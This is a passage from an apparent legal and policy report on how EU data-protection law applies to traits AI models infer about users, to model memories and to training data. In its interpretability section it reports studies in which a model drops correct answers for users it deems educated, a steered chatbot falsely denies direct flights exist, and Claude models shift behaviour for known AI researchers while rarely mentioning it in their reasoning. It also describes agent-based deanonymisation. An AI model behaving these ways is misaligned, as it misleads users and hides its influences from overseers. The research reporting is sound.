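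Of these provisions, Washington's is the most likely to cover a conclusion that never leaves a model, because its wording does not require anyone to record or disclose the inference. But it applies only if the business processes the information to associate someone with a health condition, and a chatbot that infers a likely illness while answering a question may not be doing that. Even if it is, the company needs no consent for processing that is necessary to provide a service the user requested. The swimmer asked for advice about pumps, and a sensible answer may depend on knowing why she wants one.

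Since February 2025, the AI Act has prohibited selling or using AI systems to infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. In guidelines published that month, the European Commission interprets this ban as covering only inferences from biometric data, such as faces, voices or typing rhythm. An employer that uses a camera to find out which staff are bored would break the rule, but on the Commission's reading, one that uses a chatbot to infer unhappiness from the words of an employee's message would not.

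The other ban covers systems that categorise individual people from biometric data to infer their race, political opinions, trade union membership, religion, sex life or sexual orientation. Health is not on the list, so the ban doesn't cover guessing an illness from someone's face, though the GDPR still applies. The ban also exempts labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets, which a developer might need to do to check that its training images include enough people of each ethnic origin.

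Both bans come closer than the GDPR to prohibiting an inference itself, because consent does not make the practice lawful. But they apply to placing a system on the market, putting it into service or using it, and they describe systems by their purpose. An employer that asks a general-purpose model to judge applicants' religion from their photographs is using it for a banned purpose. If the same model describes a photograph for a blind user and its activations happen to contain information about the subject's religion, nobody has used it to categorise that person. The bans would be a weak basis for objecting to information the model never reports.

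## Traits a model infers about its user while it runs

A language model's activations can carry information about traits that its users haven't stated. For example, when a swimmer asks which insulin pump is easiest to wear in the water, the activations can carry the information that she has diabetes.

Models learn to infer traits about their users without being programmed to do so. The words in a text depend partly on who wrote it, so a model predicts the next word better if its activations carry information about the writer's age, education or mood. Each layer also combines information from different parts of the text. By the end of the swimmer's message, "insulin pump", "wear" and "swimming" can together push the activations towards a pattern typical of people with diabetes. *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) argues that training on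 human ratings strengthens this tendency, because it rewards answers tailored to the person asking. In one example, a user mentions the Eiffel Tower and then asks for the exchange rate with the dollar. The model gives the rate against the euro, although the user never claimed to live in France.

Early research tested what models could say about a writer when asked. For *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) collected 520 Reddit profiles with 5,814 comments and labelled them by hand for eight attributes, including age, sex, location and income. They then had nine models guess the attributes from the comments alone. The best results matched the labels about 85% of the time, at roughly a hundredth of the cost of human labellers. GPT-4 correctly placed one commenter in Melbourne from a complaint about waiting for a "hook turn", a manoeuvre drivers make there. But in an ordinary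 chat nobody asks the model to guess, so researchers have to examine its activations to find out what it represents about the user.

### Reading a trait with a probe

A probe estimates one trait from a list of activations. In its simplest form it calculates

p = σ(w · h)

where h is the list of activations and w is a list of weights that researchers have trained for the trait. The dot means multiplying the two lists item by item and adding up the results, and σ converts the total into a probability. Suppose h is (2, −1, 0.5) and the weights for "has diabetes" are (0.8, 0.3, 1). The total is 1.6 − 0.3 + 0.5 = 1.8, which σ converts to 86%. Real lists contain thousands of numbers.

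*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes TalkTuner, a chatbot built on Meta's Llama-2-chat 13B. It uses probes to estimate the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, and displays the estimates beside the conversation. The researchers had no real chats labelled with these traits, so they used GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to play users who had them. They added a phrase such as "I think the age of this user is" to each conversation and trained the probes on the model's activations at the end of the phrase.

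The probes were right 94% to 98% of the time on conversations outside their training set. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) later trained a simple classifier on the words and letter sequences of the same conversations, without a language model.

| Trait | Probe on activations | Classifier on wording alone |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 98% | 98% |
| Gender | 94% | 92% |
| Education | 96% | 97% |
| Socioeconomic status | 97% | 96% |

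The probes' accuracy therefore can't show whether Llama had worked out anything about the user beyond what the wording gave away, because the role-play instructions made sure that the text reflected each trait. When Garg trained the classifier on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on Llama's, accuracy fell to between 76% and 90%, so the classifier had partly learned GPT-3.5's writing habits rather than clues about the trait.

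Inferring users' traits is harder in real conversations. Choi and colleagues trained a language model to answer questions about the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, and tested it on real chats whose users had filled in a survey. The trained model identified the user's gender correctly 61% of the time, compared with 56% when the researchers asked Llama directly. In 73% of cases, its answer matched the gender Llama gave the user when writing, for example, an imaginary obituary of them. Such a probe can therefore predict how the model treats a user more accurately than it predicts the user's actual traits.

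Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, studied 13 traits in three open models, including political orientation, income and emotional state. They too compared their probes with the model's own answers about the user, in this case to multiple-choice questions. Probes trained on messages with planted clues scored 0.98 or 0.99 out of 1 on similar messages, but only about 0.4 on natural conversations. Probes trained on natural conversations scored about 0.7 on such conversations. A regulator who tested a model only with artificial users could therefore badly misjudge what it represents about real ones. None of the 13 traits was an illness, so these results are only indirect evidence that a model can infer that a user has diabetes.

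Anthropic has read activations in much larger models. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a Claude model to describe activations in words and another to rebuild the activations from the description. The descriptions mentioned traits such as a user's gender or occupation when these could be inferred from the context. They also helped explain why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The activations apparently represented the user as a native Russian speaker before the model wrote any Russian. But the descriptions often contain false details, so the researchers trust recurring themes more.

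### Testing whether the model uses the trait

A probe can find information that has no effect on the model's answer. In an experiment in *It's How You Ask* (2026), prompts ended with a man's or a woman's name. A probe read the gender of the name with 71.7% accuracy, where guessing would give about 50%, but changing the name did not affect the model's outputs. The prompt's writing style was also easy to read from the activations, but it did affect the outputs. Similarly, *Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?* found that Llama 3.2-3B, a small model, encoded the user's age and updated it within one or two turns when a different user took over, but made poor use of this information.

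Steering is a way to test for use. The researcher adds a multiple of some direction v to the activations while the model is running,

h′ = h + αv

and observes whether the answer changes. In the invented example, subtracting twice the probe's weights from h gives (0.4, −1.6, −1.5), and the estimate for diabetes drops from 86% to 16%. Arithmetic alone guarantees that drop. What matters is whether the model now answers the pump question as if a healthy engineer had asked it. Researchers also add random directions of the same size for comparison, because any large disturbance can change an answer.

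Chen and colleagues wrote 30 questions for each trait, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. They steered the model towards opposite kinds of user and had GPT-4 match each answer to the kind of user it suited. GPT-4 matched 93% to 100% of the pairs correctly, depending on the trait. In one test, the chatbot first suggested both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii. When the researchers steered it towards a user of low socioeconomic status, it claimed that there were no direct flights.

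Holmov and colleagues ran 4,300 steering tests on each of their models. In Llama 3.1 8B, their trained directions changed 78% of the model's answers about the user as intended, compared with 13% for random directions. In Qwen3-8B, the trained directions changed about twice as many answers as the random ones, which changed 27%. Steering one trait in Llama also changed 37% of its answers about other traits, so the researchers had not cleanly isolated individual traits.

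Steering shows that a model can respond to a trait, but the artificial signal may be much stronger than any that a real message produces. Removing a naturally occurring signal gives better evidence. In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) wrote matched conversations that differed only in small cues, such as food, hobbies or cultural references, and never named the user's race, gender or age. Every conversation ended with a request for five films. They tested nine kinds of cue on five models, with 50 pairs of conversations for each. Four to seven kinds of cue significantly changed the recommendations, depending on the model. Cues associated with Black users and with children had a significant effect in every model, while cues associated with White users had no significant effect in any.

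The more a cue changed the activations, the more the films tended to change, with correlations of up to 0.87. In three of the models, the researchers then removed the cue's direction from the activations as the model wrote its answer. This often suppressed the effect, which shows that the activations were influencing the answer in those cases. It sometimes worked better than telling the model to ignore demographics. The method's ability to remove one trait without disturbing another varied greatly between models and traits.

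The traits a model infers about its user can also affect whether its answer is right. According to *Llama will abandon a correct answer if it thinks you're educated*, the older Llama-2-13b-chat almost always gave up a correct arithmetic answer when the user objected and the model represented that user as educated. It usually kept the answer when it represented the user as uneducated.

Users may get no sign that a model is inferring their traits. In *user awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave Claude models the names and email addresses of 280 real and invented people and compared how the models behaved. When the user was a well-known AI researcher, Claude reported slightly less confidence in predictions of its own behaviour, by 1.4 percentage points on average. For one researcher the difference was 5 points, and 22 of 24 models from several companies shifted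 in the same direction for that person. Claude's written reasoning mentioned the user's identity in only 118 of 14,066 trials, so anyone who checked only that reasoning would have missed nearly all of these effects. The effects are small, however, and the models were told the user's identity instead of inferring it.

### Applying the GDPR to activations

To bring the swimmer's case fully under the GDPR, a regulator would have to show four things:

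- The activations carry information about her.
- The provider can identify her.
- Computing the activations is processing, and perhaps profiling.
- The guess concerns a special category of data, in this case health.

The GDPR sets no minimum duration for personal data, which weakens any objection a provider can make that the information in activations lasts only moments. Providers also often keep some intermediate results for a while so that they don't have to reprocess a long conversation at every turn. The short lifetime matters more for the swimmer's rights, because there may be nothing left to correct by the time she asks for a correction. A stronger objection is that the information may be very weak evidence about any one user, for example if a readout of gender is right 61% of the time.

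The provider can usually identify the user from her account, payment details or email address. The model may receive these too. Zhong and colleagues report that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, includes a logged-in user's email address in the text the model processes.

A user without an account may still be identifiable from what she writes. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) took 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles, and removed the links and other direct identifiers. An AI agent with web search correctly identified 226 of them, and 90% of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. People who link to their own profiles are probably easier to find than people who want to stay hidden. The same method named 9 of 33 scientists from partly redacted interviews, although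 the researchers had to judge those matches themselves. Cost is no longer much of an obstacle, but providers rarely have a reason to do this to their own customers, which counts against calling it a means "reasonably likely" to be used.

The definition of personal data does not require that anyone read the data, which weakens an objection the provider may raise, that nobody reads the activations. Researchers also sometimes read them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied their method to randomly selected conversations from users who had allowed Anthropic to train on their data, and examined activations at 50 points in each. They were looking for signs that the model represented the conversation as a possible test, but the descriptions their method produces can also mention a user's traits. Safety monitors that read activations during normal use would weaken the objection further.

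Running the model on the swimmer's message is processing of personal data because the message is linked to her account, so the provider needs a legal ground whatever the activations contain. The processing is profiling only if it also evaluates her, and the provider can argue that it only wanted to answer a question about pumps. This argument is convincing if a probe can find the trait but the trait does not affect the answer. It is less convincing if the model adapts its answer to the trait, because the developer trained it to give answers that suit the user. Evaluating the user is then arguably part of how the product works, even if nobody planned it for this trait. Steering and removal experiments could become evidence, since they help show whether the trait affects the answer.

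Classifying these inferences as "profiling" would have limited legal effect, because profiling is often lawful. A user could object to it if the provider relied on legitimate interest, and Article 22 of the GDPR covers only automated decisions with serious effects. A film recommendation would hardly qualify, but a chatbot's refusal of a loan could.

The traits researchers have studied most are age, gender, education and income, which are not special categories. Health is, but the swimmer's message is probably already health data under the CJEU's case law, so the activations add little to the provider's legal difficulty. Garg's result supports the same conclusion, because if a simple classifier can infer a trait from the wording, the message already reveals it.

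The swimmer may not have realised what her question implied about her health. Even if she had written that she has diabetes, that alone would not allow the provider to use the information, because consent to the use of health data must be explicit, and telling a chatbot something in private does not make it manifestly public. A provider can often argue that it needs ordinary personal data to perform its contract with the user, but the rules for special-category data, which includes health data, contain no general exception of that kind. The provider could ask users for explicit consent when they sign up, but this would not cover a question the swimmer asked on behalf of her mother, because she cannot consent for her mother.

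### Face templates and number plates

No court has decided whether a model's activations are personal data. The nearest rulings concern numbers that software derives from faces. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act requires written consent before a company collects a scan of someone's "face geometry". In *Patel v. Facebook* (2019), the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit let users sue over the face templates Facebook made from their photographs to suggest whom to tag. It held that creating a template without consent could invade a person's concrete privacy interests.

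*Zellmer v. Meta* (2024) reached the opposite result. Clayton Zellmer had never used Facebook, but friends had uploaded photographs of him. Facebook's software turned each face into a string of numbers called a face signature and compared it with the stored templates of users. Zellmer had no template to match, and Facebook did not keep his signature. The Ninth Circuit accepted that the Illinois act protects people who don't use the service. But it held that the act covers only data that can identify a person, and that Zellmer had not raised a genuine dispute about Meta's evidence that face signatures cannot identify anyone.

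Comparing activations to Zellmer's face signature would be a weak argument for a provider under the GDPR, even though both are short-lived numbers that mean nothing to a human reader. The Illinois act regulates identifiers, so the numbers themselves must be able to identify someone, whereas the GDPR regulates any information that relates to an identifiable person, even if the identification comes from elsewhere, such as the swimmer's login. Her login makes her similar to the Facebook users in *Patel*, whose templates belonged to named accounts. Zellmer's closest counterpart is someone who uses a chatbot without an account and writes nothing that identifies her.

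Germany's Federal Constitutional Court took a stricter view of brief processing in 2018, in a case about automatic number-plate checks by the Bavarian police. It held that a check interferes with the rights of every driver whose plate the system reads, even if it finds no match and deletes the plate at once. The case concerned the police and the German constitution, and a number plate identifies a vehicle far more directly than an activation identifies a user. Still, the ruling weighs against the idea that processing is harmless merely because it is brief.

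### When a good answer depends on the guess

The best answer to the pump question depends on who is asking. A swimmer with diabetes needs to know how long she can safely take the pump off, an engineer may want to know about seals and water pressure, and a parent may want to know how to keep the pump attached to a child. A model with no information about the likely reader would have to cover all of these or ask whom the pump is for. Asking gives the swimmer control over what she reveals, but it doesn't obviously use less personal data. If she replies "for me, I'm diabetic", her diagnosis is now in the chat history, whereas the model's guess about it might have disappeared with the activations.

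The false claim about flights to Hawaii came from the same kind of mechanism, but it left the user worse off. As a rule of thumb for telling such cases apart, Choi and colleagues suggest asking whether a fully informed user would endorse the adaptation. The swimmer probably would, but a traveller on a low income would not want the chatbot to hide the direct flights. A rule about how the trait is used can make this distinction, but a ban on representing the trait would prevent both the false claim and the useful advice. A ban might also affect other traits, because steering one trait in Llama often changed answers about others.

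### Saved memories and user profiles

The legal case is much stronger when a chatbot saves what it has inferred. Many chatbots have a memory feature that stores facts from one conversation and inserts them into later ones. KC and colleagues point out that entries in such a memory are easy to look up and remove, unlike facts in the model's weights.

Suppose a chatbot's memory contains the line "User has type 1 diabetes and swims". The line is attached to the user's account and lasts until someone deletes it, and anyone with access can read it. Its purpose is to tailor later answers to her characteristics, so it is difficult to deny that the provider is evaluating her. She can demand to see the line and, if she doesn't have diabetes, to have it corrected. Switching on the memory feature may be evidence that she agreed to it, but the provider would still need explicit consent or another exception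 for the health information.

A saved memory can also connect a user with facts the model has memorised. Zhong and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a user's name and professional background and asked what it knew about the user. It recalled specific public achievements for 61% to 71% of the famous people they tested. If someone's details are in the weights, a name saved in a memory file may be enough to bring those details into an unrelated conversation.

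Information can cause harm when it moves from one conversation to another, even if every step seems lawful. KC and colleagues describe a cancer survivor who has the right under national law not to tell an insurer about the old diagnosis. With the memory feature on, the survivor tells a chatbot about the fear that the cancer will return, and later asks it for help with an insurance form. The draft answers never mention cancer, but they refer to regular hospital check-ups and a "health-related" career break. The insurer's software then rates the applicant as a higher risk. The GDPR's purpose limitation principle covers part of this problem, but a provider that describes its purpose as general assistance could argue that this includes both comforting someone and filling in their insurance form.

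## Training on behavioural and scraped data

A chatbot provider can train its next model on the user conversations it keeps. The GDPR applies to this training, but it only indirectly limits what the finished model represents, by restricting the training data. A rule that keeps patient forums out of the data can prevent a model from memorising diagnoses posted there, but it cannot prevent the model from inferring that a user who asks about insulin pumps has diabetes.

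The effect of such rules also depends on the source of the data. A model trained on scraped web text can learn facts about people who have never dealt with its developer. A company's own records of chats, posts and clicks also show how different kinds of people write and what they do next, so training on them can improve the model's guesses about users. Some datasets exist specifically to teach models to predict human behaviour.

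### Scraped public text

A developer that scrapes a patient forum collects the posts for a purpose of its own, so purpose limitation mainly requires it to state that purpose at the start. The legitimate-interest test is more demanding. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* apply this test to scraping by private companies. The board adopted the draft for public consultation on 7 July 2026 and may still change it.

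The first step, naming a legitimate interest, is easy and rules out little data. If the developer does not yet know how people will use the model, the EDPB recommends describing the aim of development, including whether it is commercial or scientific.

Next, the personal data must be necessary for that aim. According to the draft, data minimisation does not forbid training on large volumes of data, but narrow collection criteria "may be crucial" and synthetic or pseudonymised data may be a less intrusive alternative. A developer can reasonably argue that a model needs information about who governed France, but would struggle to explain why it needs a private person's phone number. The EDPB suggests filtering out such numbers by their format.

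The last step, the balancing of interests, depends partly on what people could expect. Users can expect developers to train on their posts if the platform allows scraping and tells them so, but not if it forbids such use and blocks scrapers, for example with a robots.txt file, which lists the pages automated visitors should avoid.

A model's abilities also carry some legal weight in the balancing step. The EDPB lists risks including that a model might infer further information about people, profile them or identify authors who wanted to stay anonymous, and it notes that the impact of models can change with their capability. Training on the same scraped text could therefore become harder to justify as models get better at drawing conclusions from it. The draft does not specify how capable a model would have to be, and it lets developers offset the risks with safeguards such as removing duplicates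 and offering an opt-out before collection.

In one of the EDPB's examples, a developer generally passes the test. It uses only freely accessible text that people have manifestly made public themselves, limits memorisation, and helps people exercise their rights. No frontier developer could easily restrict itself to such text, because much of the web consists of people writing about other people.

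### A company's own user records

The scraping guidelines don't cover data that a company already holds about its users, but the GDPR still applies to that data. Purpose limitation is a greater obstacle here, because the company collected the data for another purpose, such as running a social network. Under Article 6(4) of the GDPR, whether a new purpose is compatible with the original one depends on the link between the two, the company's relationship with the user, the sensitivity of the data, the consequences for the user and any safeguards.

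These factors favour training on public posts over private chats. People who post publicly expect strangers to read what they write, but the swimmer who asks a chatbot about insulin pumps expects only an answer. People rarely think of their clicks as something they have written or shared, yet a long record of clicks can reveal a lot about them.

The CJEU considered a similar kind of data in *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (2023). Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, had ordered Meta to stop linking Facebook users' accounts to data about their activity on other websites and apps unless they consented. Many of those sites contained Facebook components, such as "Like" buttons, that sent Meta data about visits. Meta challenged the order, and a German court referred questions about the GDPR to the CJEU.

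Meta argued, among other things, that it used the data to improve its products. The CJEU accepted that product improvement can be a legitimate interest, but doubted that it could outweigh users' rights in this case, because the processing was on a very large scale, affected users significantly and was not something they could reasonably expect. The court was especially doubtful where the user was a child.

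A company that trains a model on its users' clicks would face much the same objections. Its case would be stronger if it used only public posts and removed account names first. It may be easier to show necessity than it is for scraped text, since a company that wants its chatbot to handle real questions can argue that invented ones are no substitute. But the company could ask its users for consent, which a developer that scrapes the web can't realistically do.

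In October 2026, the Cologne Regional Court ruled that Snapchat needs users' explicit consent to use what they tell its chatbot, My AI, for advertising, according to Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *Snapchat darf KI-Chatdaten nicht einfach für Werbung nutzen* (2026). Removing a memorised message from a model is harder than deleting an advertising profile. However, a company could argue that training on messages is less intrusive than using them for advertising, because training does not target the person who wrote them.

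### Datasets built to predict behaviour

Centaur, a model published in 2025, is a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B trained further on more than 10 million choices that over 60,000 people made in psychology experiments. A company could build a similar behavioural dataset from purchases, clicks or movements.

The developer of such a model can state its purpose precisely, so purpose limitation is a problem only if someone first collected the records for a different purpose. The GDPR treats reuse for scientific research as compatible with the original purpose, given suitable safeguards. Psychologists who reuse data from old experiments therefore have an easier case than a retailer that sells its customers' purchase histories to an AI company.

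Under the legitimate-interest test, a developer could name an interest such as detecting fraud, which the EDPB has accepted as a possible example. The necessity step is harder. The developer would have to explain why it needs identifiable records, because a model can learn that people buy umbrellas when it rains without knowing who bought them. The balancing step depends heavily on the intended use, since predicting how many umbrellas a shop will sell affects its customers far less than predicting which of them will fall into debt.

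Removing names often does not make behavioural records anonymous. In 2015, Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues studied three months of credit card records from 1.1 million people. The place and day of four purchases were enough to single out 90% of them.

If a developer manages to anonymise the records, the GDPR no longer applies to training on them. The resulting model may still predict strangers' behaviour very well. Under the EDPB's draft on anonymisation, patterns that hold for people in general would not make the model's weights personal data. The GDPR would start to apply when someone used the model on an identifiable person. Restrictions on training data therefore do least to limit a model's ability to predict people, even when a developer builds that ability deliberately.

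### One sensitive item in a web-scale corpus

All of this concerns ordinary personal data. For special categories, the developer also needs one of the exceptions in Article 9 of the GDPR.

*Meta v Bundeskartellamt* made this requirement very broad. The CJEU held that a record of someone's visits to websites can count as special-category data if it reveals, for example, their sexual orientation, politics or health. Visiting a site connected with one of these subjects is enough, even if the person types nothing there. The visit does not make the information manifestly public. Clicking "Like" does so only if the user has knowingly chosen settings that show the click to an unlimited number of people.

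The case also established that one sensitive item can bring a whole mixed dataset under the prohibition if the company cannot separate the items when it collects them. In a hypothetical scrape of 3 billion pages, where one page in a thousand contains a sensitive item that no exception covers, the prohibition could therefore apply to all 3 billion if the developer could not separate the items at collection.

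3 billion × 0.001 = 3 million pages

A filter that catches 99.9% of these pages leaves 3,000, and one is enough. To leave fewer than one page on average, the filter would have to catch more than 99.99997% of them. Such a filter is hard to imagine because CJEU case law also covers facts from which someone could deduce a sensitive trait. Software can search for "diabetes", but it cannot reliably tell when a partner's name reveals someone's sexual orientation.

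The exception for data that people have manifestly made public would cover some of these pages. It might cover a woman's post about her diabetes if she wrote it under her own name on a forum open to everyone, but it would not cover a post in which her sister mentions the diagnosis.

A developer could also argue that it can separate the items because each web page is its own file. But it would have to know which files to remove, and the EDPB concedes in its scraping guidelines that this is often impossible to judge before collection. Taken literally, the ruling would therefore prohibit almost every web-scale corpus, and no frontier model trained on one could have been lawful in Europe.

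### The EDPB's comparison with search engines

To avoid this outcome, the EDPB relies on *GC and Others*, a 2019 ruling on Google. Four people had asked Google to remove links from the search results for their names. One link led to a satirical video about an alleged affair with a mayor, and others led to reports of a conviction for sexual offences against children. Google refused, and the French regulator rejected their complaints.

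The CJEU held that the prohibition on processing sensitive data applies to search engines within their "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". In practice, a search engine has to assess a sensitive result when the person concerned asks for its removal. A strict prohibition would have made the service unlawful even without a complaint, because a search engine cannot avoid indexing sensitive pages.

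In paragraphs 67 to 77 of the draft, the EDPB suggests that the same reasoning can apply to a developer that scrapes the web if it meets four conditions:

- Its processing is relevantly similar to that of a search engine.
- It collects sensitive data only incidentally, meaning that it does not intend to collect them and some get through despite its precautions.
- It is difficult or impossible to tell in advance whether the data include sensitive items, and so to keep them out.
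- It takes the measures within its power to prevent the spread of sensitive data.

The developer must be able to prove all this in each case, and the EDPB warns against treating the ruling as a general exemption. A developer could not call the sensitive items incidental if it never tried to filter its data, or if it scraped patient forums to teach its model about illness.

Under these measures, the developer would define precise criteria before collection, filter out special categories and exclude the types of site where sensitive data are a normal part of the content. This should rule out the patient forum containing the woman's diagnosis. If somebody had copied her post to a general blog, the developer would have to delete the copy from the dataset as soon as it identified it. She could also ask for deletion, and would only have to give a plausible indication that the post concerned her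 health.

During development, the developer would have to make sensitive data, such as a person's diagnosis, hard to extract from the model, test the model against current privacy attacks and filter its outputs. Once the model was in use, its operator would have to monitor the outputs and block the diagnosis if it appeared. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) treats unlearning as a longer-term possibility, so for now it relies largely on filters, which could leave the diagnosis in the weights. The adequacy of these filters is disputed.

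The comparison with search engines is persuasive in one respect, since neither Google nor a developer that collects billions of pages can have a person read each one. But Google can remove a link in seconds, and the page stays with whoever published it. A developer keeps its own copy, and a model trained on it may repeat the diagnosis without a link to the source. The EDPB partly makes up for this difference by requiring developers to do much more before anyone complains than the CJEU required of Google.

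The draft's section on special categories does not mention the mixed-dataset rule from *Meta v Bundeskartellamt*. That case can perhaps be reconciled with the Google case because Meta knew whose browsing it was recording and attached it to their accounts, whereas Google indexed pages without trying to learn about anybody. Only the CJEU can decide whether a developer that scrapes the web should be treated more like Google, because it knows little about the people in its data, or more like Meta, because it uses the data to build its own product.

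A company that trains on its own users' chats could hardly claim to resemble a search engine, because it has an account for every user and can ask for consent before it uses anything sensitive they write.

### Meta's training on European posts

In the best-known dispute, Meta told Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) in March 2024 that it planned to train its language model on public content that adults had shared on its own platforms, Facebook and Instagram. The DPC oversees Meta because the company's European headquarters are in Ireland. According to the *DPC statement on Meta AI*, the regulator raised concerns, and Meta paused the plan in June. That month noyb, a campaign group founded by Max Schrems, announced complaints in 11 EU countries, arguing that Meta needed users' consent.

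Meta revived the plan in April 2025, and a consumer organisation from the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia asked the Cologne Higher Regional Court for an urgent ban. The night before the hearing, the Irish regulator announced that it accepted Meta's changes. Agence Europe reports that Meta had to confirm by October 2025 that the changes were still in place.

The Cologne court rejected the application on 23 May 2025. Applying the three-step test, it found that Meta had a legitimate interest in training its models, that no equally effective and less intrusive method was available, and that this interest outweighed the users' rights. It relied on several safeguards:

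- Meta would use only public content, which search engines could also find.
- It had announced the plan and told users about it.
- Users could object or make their posts private.
- The training data would not include direct identifiers such as users' names or email addresses.

The court accepted that the posts would include special categories of data. It considered that users had made information about themselves public by posting it openly. For information about other people, it relied on *GC and Others* and held that the prohibition on processing such data takes effect only when the person concerned asks for removal. The EDPB's later draft is stricter because it would require filtering before anyone asks, but it does not cover a company's own records.

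Taylor Wessing (2025) and others report that Meta began training on 27 May, the day the court published its reasons. In *AI hot mess*, the legal scholar Pesch sharply criticises the ruling. The court gave weight to informal statements by a Meta manager and to a one-page press release in which the Irish regulator cited no provision of the GDPR. Meta's privacy policy also mentioned training on information from third parties, which its public announcements had left out. An objection stops only future use of someone's data, so it does not remove anything a model has already learned.

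Pesch also acknowledges that Meta gave people more control than its rivals did. Many X users, for example, learned from a viral post that X was training its model Grok on their tweets by default.

Two people who attended the Cologne hearing told Pesch that the Hamburg commissioner had abandoned the position, taken in the authority's 2024 discussion paper, that language models contain no personal data. The court's three-page minutes record that the commissioner made a statement but give no details. The commissioner also announced urgent action against Meta, but dropped it after the ruling for the sake of a consistent European approach.

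So far, the attempts to stop Meta have failed. In August 2025, the Higher Regional Court of Schleswig-Holstein dismissed another application because the matter was not urgent enough. noyb's online case log lists one of its complaints as "Lost" after the Irish regulator's decision of 16 March 2026, but does not give the regulator's reasons.

These outcomes don't settle whether the training was lawful. Both German rulings came from urgent proceedings, in which courts examine the evidence only briefly. The Irish regulator's acceptance in 2025 was not a formal finding either. The Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes the regulator's supervision of AI products as voluntary engagement before launch, separate from formal inquiries.

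### The proposed changes to the GDPR

Article 88c of the European Commission's Digital Omnibus would settle part of this dispute by naming legitimate interest as a ground for processing personal data to develop and operate AI.

In April 2026, the member states opposed this article in a compromise text described in Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*, although the EDPB had been willing to accept it with safeguards. By June, most of what remained of the AI reforms had moved into explanatory passages and future guidance, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). But the article returned as Article 88bis in a leaked draft from the Irish presidency in September, and teachers' unions objected in ETUCE's *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026). The Council included the article in the negotiating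 position it adopted on 21 October 2026.

KIberblick explains that Article 88bis would let companies rely on legitimate interest, instead of consent, to develop and operate AI. They would still have to weigh their interest against the rights of the people concerned. Safeguards and the right to object would apply to all AI processing, even if the company relied on another legal ground.

In noyb's *AI* (2026), a statement published two days after the Council's decision, Schrems calls the change a "digital expropriation" of Europeans. On noyb's reading, the law would assume that an AI company's interests normally prevail, even over those of people who have never been its customers, and even for chats and posts from decades ago. The organisation also argues that the promised safeguards add little, because the right to object and the duty to comply with the GDPR already exist.

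Noyb is right about the safeguards, but its claim that AI processing would become lawful "automatically" is hard to reconcile with KIberblick's account, in which the balancing test remains. The larger risk is probably how regulators and courts would apply that test. If the legislature has named AI training as a legitimate interest, a company can argue that it should be refused only in exceptional cases. The change might matter most for private chats and clicks, where companies' claims are now weakest.

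The Council's case rests on simplicity and cost. The Irish minister Thomas Byrne, quoted by White, said the measures would "reduce compliance costs and boost competitiveness and innovation". The think tank CERRE argues more specifically that uncertainty about the legal ground for training has held back European AI development. The Cologne and Irish outcomes weaken this argument somewhat, because Meta went ahead without the amendment. But a smaller company might not risk a lawsuit to find out whether its safeguards are enough.

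In comments that the Council of the EU (2026) collected in March, Latvia objected that an exception for AI would undermine the GDPR's neutrality between technologies.

The Council's position leaves the wording of the definition of personal data unchanged but adds an Article 25a on pseudonymised data. According to KIberblick, such data would not be personal for a third party that cannot identify the people behind them, but would become personal again if that party passed them to someone who can. This could help a developer that buys behavioural records with codes in place of names, provided it cannot work out whose records they are.

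The Council would allow developers to process sensitive "special category" data that end up in training data incidentally, but not data they collect on purpose. A developer that found such data would have to delete them or, if that was not feasible, keep them out of the model's outputs. The Commission's original wording, reproduced by CED (2026), also requires measures to avoid collecting sensitive data.

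These duties resemble the EDPB's measures for scraped text, but a statutory exception would be much more secure for developers than a comparison with Google, because they would no longer have to show that they resemble a search engine. The mixed-dataset rule would also lose most of its force against them. The exception could extend beyond scraping to a company's own records. Agence Europe reports that an earlier draft from the Cyprus presidency would have excluded data collected through users' prompts. Under that draft, a provider could not have used the exception to train on the swimmer's question.

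Reports conflict on how Germany voted. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, writes that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, while noyb says that Germany supported it. Neither cites an official record of the vote. Even if Germany voted against it, the objections that Rudl and KIberblick report concern cookies, trade secrets and the lack of an impact assessment, not training on personal data.

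None of these changes is law yet. The European Parliament expects to adopt its position in February 2027, and its political camps were still far apart in October 2026, according to Ströbele Romero's *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (2026).

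## Lawsuits, complaints and orders over what models contain

As of early December 2026, there is no public record of a court or regulator ordering a frontier developer to remove information about a person from a model's weights. A copyright judgment against OpenAI comes closest. The court found that OpenAI's models contain the lyrics of nine songs and forbade the company to store those lyrics on infrastructure in Germany. OpenAI has appealed. Privacy regulators have mostly dealt with training data and outputs. Italy's regulator fined OpenAI €15 million over ChatGPT, but a court has annulled the fine.

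### Song lyrics in Munich and photographs in London

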